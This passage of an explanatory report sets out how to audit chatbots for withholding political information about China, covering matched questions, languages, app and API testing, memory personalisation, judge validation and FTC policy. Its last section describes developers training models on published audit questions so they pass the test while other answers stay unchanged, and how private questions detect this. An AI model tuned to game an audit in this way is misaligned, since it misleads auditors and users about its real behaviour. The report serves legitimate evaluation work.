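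Ordinary users' questions give a better idea of what people lose in practice. The auditor can take them from question-and-answer sites or public collections of chatbot conversations. Few of these questions are about politics, so the auditor needs a lot of them to find much withholding. People may also stop asking about subjects that a chatbot has refused to discuss, which would make a restrictive chatbot look more open than it is. It's best to use both sources and report their results separately, because a combined average would depend on how many questions came from each.

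The auditor should keep the wording close to what people would write. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). But when Princeton researchers had ChatGPT users ask for voting advice in more ordinary language, only 2 of 576 answers recommended a candidate outright. A forced choice can reveal a leaning that a model normally keeps to itself, but it's a poor guide to what voters read. (Convovo also used the developer interface instead of the app, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.)

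Each question also needs its own conversation. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises an older study for putting dozens of questions in one prompt, which can change the answers.

### Matching each question with one about another country

Every question about China needs a matching question about somewhere else. Requests for help are the easiest to match. Liu and colleagues changed only the names of the cities and the government in their experiment, and the requests about China and foreign democracies both averaged 55.5 words. Factual questions are harder to match because no two massacres or dissidents are the same.

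A leader's fame can also distort the comparison. Models are trained on far more text about Donald Trump than about the King of Cambodia, which may make a limerick about Trump easier to generate. The Oversight Board therefore asked about offices and institutions as well as named leaders.

The choice of comparison country can also hide control. If the Board had compared China only with Taiwan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have looked less selective than it was, because it also refused nearly half of the requests about Taiwan. It is safer to use several comparison countries, and at least one should be another authoritarian state. A small gap between two countries can hide heavy withholding about both, as it can with two languages, so the auditor should report both rates as well as the gap.

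### Facts, languages and repeats

The auditor lists the reference facts for both questions in a pair before collecting any answers. The audit covers only the facts on this list. It's a good idea to leave a dated copy with someone outside the project, so nobody can adjust the list to suit the results.

The Oversight Board tested models only in English because a model may be weaker in some languages, and that weakness is easy to mistake for a difference in how it treats countries. Using one language makes countries easier to compare, but someone in Bangkok would probably ask about the Thai king in Thai. Liu and colleagues included French in some of their tests as a neutral third language. If a model behaves the same way in Chinese and French but differently in English, the cause is probably not specific to Chinese. An audit about China should therefore use at least Chinese, English and one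 unrelated language, with native speakers checking the translations.

*Model Audit* used Google Translate so that its judges could compare Chinese and English answers in the same language. But translation can turn a distinctive official phrase into an ordinary one, so someone who reads Chinese should check the original for official wording.

The auditor also has to decide how often to repeat each question. An auditor who can collect 1,000 answers could ask 1,000 questions once or 100 questions ten times. If a chatbot always refuses some questions and never refuses others, repeats add nothing, and 1,000 different questions give a much better estimate of the refusal rate. If it refuses every question with the same probability, repeats are just as useful as new questions. Real chatbots fall between these two cases, and five repeats is a common compromise.

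All of this measures a chatbot at one moment. A team at MIT questioned 12 models almost daily for four months before the 2024 US election, using more than 12,000 prompts, and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues for this kind of regular monitoring because it can detect changes that companies don't announce, but acknowledges that it is costly and complex. A cheaper option would be to ask a small set of questions every week and repeat the full audit when the answers change.

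### Testing the app as well as the developer interface

Most researchers use software to send questions directly to a model through its developer interface, or API. This is fast and easy to repeat, but most people use an app, which adds search, filters and hidden instructions.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models' results differ between the API and the chat websites. Between March and May 2026, the researchers gave seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini nine tests on subjects such as science, mathematics, social bias and flattery. They asked each question five times with memory turned off, and sent it to the API and the website within seconds of each other.

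Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the websites. Some gaps were much larger, reaching 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on one reasoning test. Two answers to the same question agreed 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the websites. Rankings also changed, with GPT 5.4 Thinking beating GPT 5.3 Instant on a test of social bias through the API but losing to it on the website.

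The researchers then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the websites but barely changed the accuracy gap. They couldn't confirm that the API and the websites ran the same models, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models.

None of these tests was about political information, so an auditor can't use the 3.4 points to correct a political audit. But the tests are a good reason to put at least some of the questions to both the app and the API. The settings also matter. The Oversight Board told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have led to fewer refusals than an ordinary user would get.

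Apps are harder to test at scale, and their terms of service may forbid automated questions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests that outsiders who can't test a product directly may be able to build a copy of it, as with Khanmigo, an educational chatbot whose underlying model is publicly known. But Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the behaviour of the websites they studied even with copies of the websites' instructions, so results from a copy need to be checked against at least a few answers from the real product.

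### What ChatGPT tells different people

An auditor normally tests an app with a new account, but real users have a history. ChatGPT can tailor its answers using what it remembers from earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 users' accounts. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and about half contained psychological insights about the user.

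*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how Princeton researchers tested whether this affects political answers. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Participants first described their politics in a survey that the researchers didn't share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that used their accounts to send ChatGPT questions, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption and how tariffs had affected the country.

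The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told the memory setting.

The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. If an answer with memory differs from one without it by half a point, but two answers without memory also differ by half a point, memory may have had no effect. In the study, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than this ordinary variation, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

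These effects are small and seem to come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and they call the results preliminary. The post has already changed. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes a version in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The audit measured political slant, so it can't show whether memory changes which facts an answer leaves out. It may also understate total personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and general location even with memory off. Participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it, which protected their privacy but could have removed some of the most personal answers.

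The same method would be useful in an audit about China. Ozerov found that models generally gave answers less favourable to China when told they were working for an American company. A chatbot might likewise withhold more from someone whose earlier conversations suggest they live in Shanghai, and a test with new accounts would miss this. Auditors who can't recruit real users could create accounts with invented histories, but those histories may not resemble real conversations.

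### Checking the model judge against people

An audit like this can produce many thousands of answers, so a model judge usually has to label most of them. The auditor needs to check the judge's labels against human labels for every form.

The Oversight Board's procedure is a good example. The researchers used 1,090 human-labelled responses to refine a separate judge for each of their seven types of request. They then tested the judges on 390 other responses, each labelled by two people who saw neither the judge's label nor each other's. The judges matched the final human labels 97% of the time. Agreement between the human reviewers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.964, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

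A judge that reliably detects refusals may still be poor at detecting omissions or substitutions. Liu and colleagues' AI judges matched human labels on refusals with a kappa of 0.94, but agreed with each other only 86.5% of the time when they had to identify partial help. Pan and Xu's software agreed with people on over 90% of refusals, but on only 83% of completely inaccurate answers.

A high agreement rate can be misleading when a form is rare. If 4% of answers contain flooding, a judge that never labels anything as flooding will still match human labels 96% of the time. For each form, the auditor therefore needs both the judge's sensitivity (the share of answers with the form that it detects) and its specificity (the share of answers without the form that it leaves unlabelled).

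Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers contain flooding, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It correctly labels 32 of the 40 but also mislabels 48 of the other 960 as flooded. Its total is therefore 80 flooded answers, or 8%, when the true rate is 4%. A judge tends to overcount rare forms because most answers don't contain them, so even a low error rate on those answers produces many false positives.

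If the auditor knows both figures, a formula can correct the total:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04, or 4%.

A small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity is really 0.93, the true rate is only 1.4%, and if it is 0.97, the true rate is 6.5%. To measure a specificity of about 0.95 to within two percentage points, people would have to label around 450 answers that don't contain the form.

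The Oversight Board's judges had a sensitivity of 0.976 and a specificity of 0.973. Correcting for their errors would lower the refusal rate for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries from 34% to 33%, and the rate for permissive places from 14% to 12%, so the Board's main finding would hardly change. But for Grok 4 Fast, which refused none of these requests, the same correction gives a refusal rate of −3%. A negative rate is impossible, so the judges must have had a lower false-alarm rate on Grok's answers than on the full set. Error rates vary between models and types of request, so the auditor should check them separately for each model and type where possible.

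### A sample scorecard

The scorecard below uses invented data for two chatbot apps. The auditor asked each app 200 questions about China and 200 matched questions about other countries, asking each question five times in Chinese. The rates are corrected for the judge's errors, and one answer can count towards several rows.

| Measure | Model A, China | Model A, elsewhere | Model B, China | Model B, elsewhere |
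|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 12% | 11% | 12% | 2% |
| Deflection | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Omission | 30% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Substitution: false claim | 3% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| Substitution: official position | 2% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| Narrative flooding | 2% | 1% | 12% | 1% |
| Average fact coverage | 65% | 78% | 66% | 84% |

Models A and B refuse questions about China equally often. Model A refuses almost as often about other countries, which suggests general caution, while Model B's refusals are concentrated on China. An audit that only counted refusals about China would miss this difference. The models differ even more in their answers, with Model A mostly leaving out important facts about China and Model B more often giving the government's position or making false claims. Average fact coverage is almost the same for both, so it would not reveal this difference either.

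The small differences in the table mean very little. If a model treats a question the same way every time, asking it five times is no more informative than asking once. In that case, the true refusal rate for China could be about 4.5 percentage points above or below 12%. A real scorecard should give a range for each figure, state the model version and test dates, and report results separately for each language and for the app and the API.

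### Whether to combine the results into one score

Most people won't read a table with seven rows, but they could use a single combined score. A school choosing a chatbot wants to know which one is better, and companies are more likely to respond to a ranking that newspapers can report. A company also couldn't improve a combined score just by replacing refusals with omissions, as it could with a refusal rate.

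To combine the forms of control into one score, auditors have to decide how much each form counts. If we add up the rates for each form on questions about China, Model A scores 55 and Model B scores 60, so Model B is worse. If we count omissions twice because users rarely notice them, the scores become 85 and 70, and the ranking reverses. Nobody has measured the harm from each form well enough to settle the weights, and a company would prefer weights that favour its own model.

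An audit should therefore present the separate results first. If people need a single number, the share of answers that contain every critical fact and no false claim is easier to defend than a weighted total, because it describes what the reader gets. That share would still miss flooding and official opinions.

### Who would use the results

Regulators are one audience for such an audit. The US Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, has proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. A claim or omission is deceptive under that law if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decision about a product, as Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products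 and Services* explains.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC thinks AI companies' own advertising has led people to expect the best answer the technology can give. Steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users could therefore be deceptive. The FTC (2026) is particularly concerned about companies with undisclosed ideological objectives. It also suggests that federal law may override state laws such as Colorado's AI act, which it thinks pushes companies to alter their models' answers. The policy statement is still a proposal, and public comments closed on 31 July 2026.

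Critics with quite different politics oppose the FTC's proposed policy on "ideological bias". Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warns against turning the agency into a "Federal Truth Commission". EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the policy would violate the First Amendment by restricting speech based on viewpoint, and that requiring disclaimers would compel companies to speak. National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the agency wrongly treats efforts to reduce discrimination as making AI less accurate. Calvert points out that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

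Others want the policy to go further. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks the agency to require companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on state sources from adversarial governments.

An audit could give the FTC much better evidence than hypothetical examples, but it couldn't prove a case of this kind by itself. It might show that a model repeatedly leaves out the same facts, but the agency would also need evidence that the company had steered the model that way. That evidence is more likely to be in internal documents and training instructions. There is also a serious risk that officials would pursue answers they dislike and ignore similar distortions that suit them. Publishing the questions, facts and scoring rules would make such selective enforcement easier to spot, though it wouldn't remove the constitutional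 objections.

The Oversight Board's recommendations depend less on deciding which answers are true. It wants developers to publish policies for dealing with government demands that conflict with human rights law, and to look for restrictions their models have picked up by accident. Developers should also give business and government customers standard documents about how they manage these risks. The Board also proposes telling users when the law or government pressure has affected an answer, which has some precedent. In 2024, on the Board's recommendation, Meta began telling people when it had removed their posts because of a government request.

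The access an audit needs depends on who will use its results. A ministry that wants to build its own service on a model needs results from the API or the downloadable weights, while a consumer group needs them from the app. Journalists can test an app by hand, but a large test requires permission to automate the questions or volunteers who will share the answers they receive. Only people with access to a company's records can check whether a notice about a government request is true.

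### When developers train for the test

Once an audit affects a company's reputation or sales, the company has a reason to train its model on the published questions. Wang and colleagues note that test scores can be too high when a model has seen the questions, or close paraphrases of them, during training. The company could teach its model to give a perfect answer about Tiananmen Square while leaving its answers about less famous crackdowns unchanged. It could also add every fact on the audit's list to answers that are still full of official praise.

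Auditors can publish some questions and keep others private until after the test. If a model covers 90% of the facts on the published questions and 60% on equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned the published questions. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should check that other models score similarly on both sets. Paraphrasing the published questions can also show whether a model has only learned particular wordings.

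The company receives the auditor's private questions as soon as they are sent to its service, so the auditor needs new questions for each round, ideally about recent events as well as old ones. Where the terms of service allow it, the auditor can send them from ordinary accounts, which makes it harder for the company to recognise the test and treat it differently. After each round, the auditor can publish the questions and fact lists so that other people can check the work.

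If the questions are secret, a company can't challenge a badly written one, and the public has to trust the auditor until they are published. An independent reviewer could check them before then. Reusing a small set of questions each year would still allow comparisons over time, although those results would become less reliable as developers learned the questions.

Training a model in response to an audit can be legitimate. If a developer finds that its model omits the killings in Tiananmen Square and trains it to include them, users who ask about 1989 get a better answer. Auditors can then use the new private questions to check whether the model has also become more open about subjects that weren't in the test.
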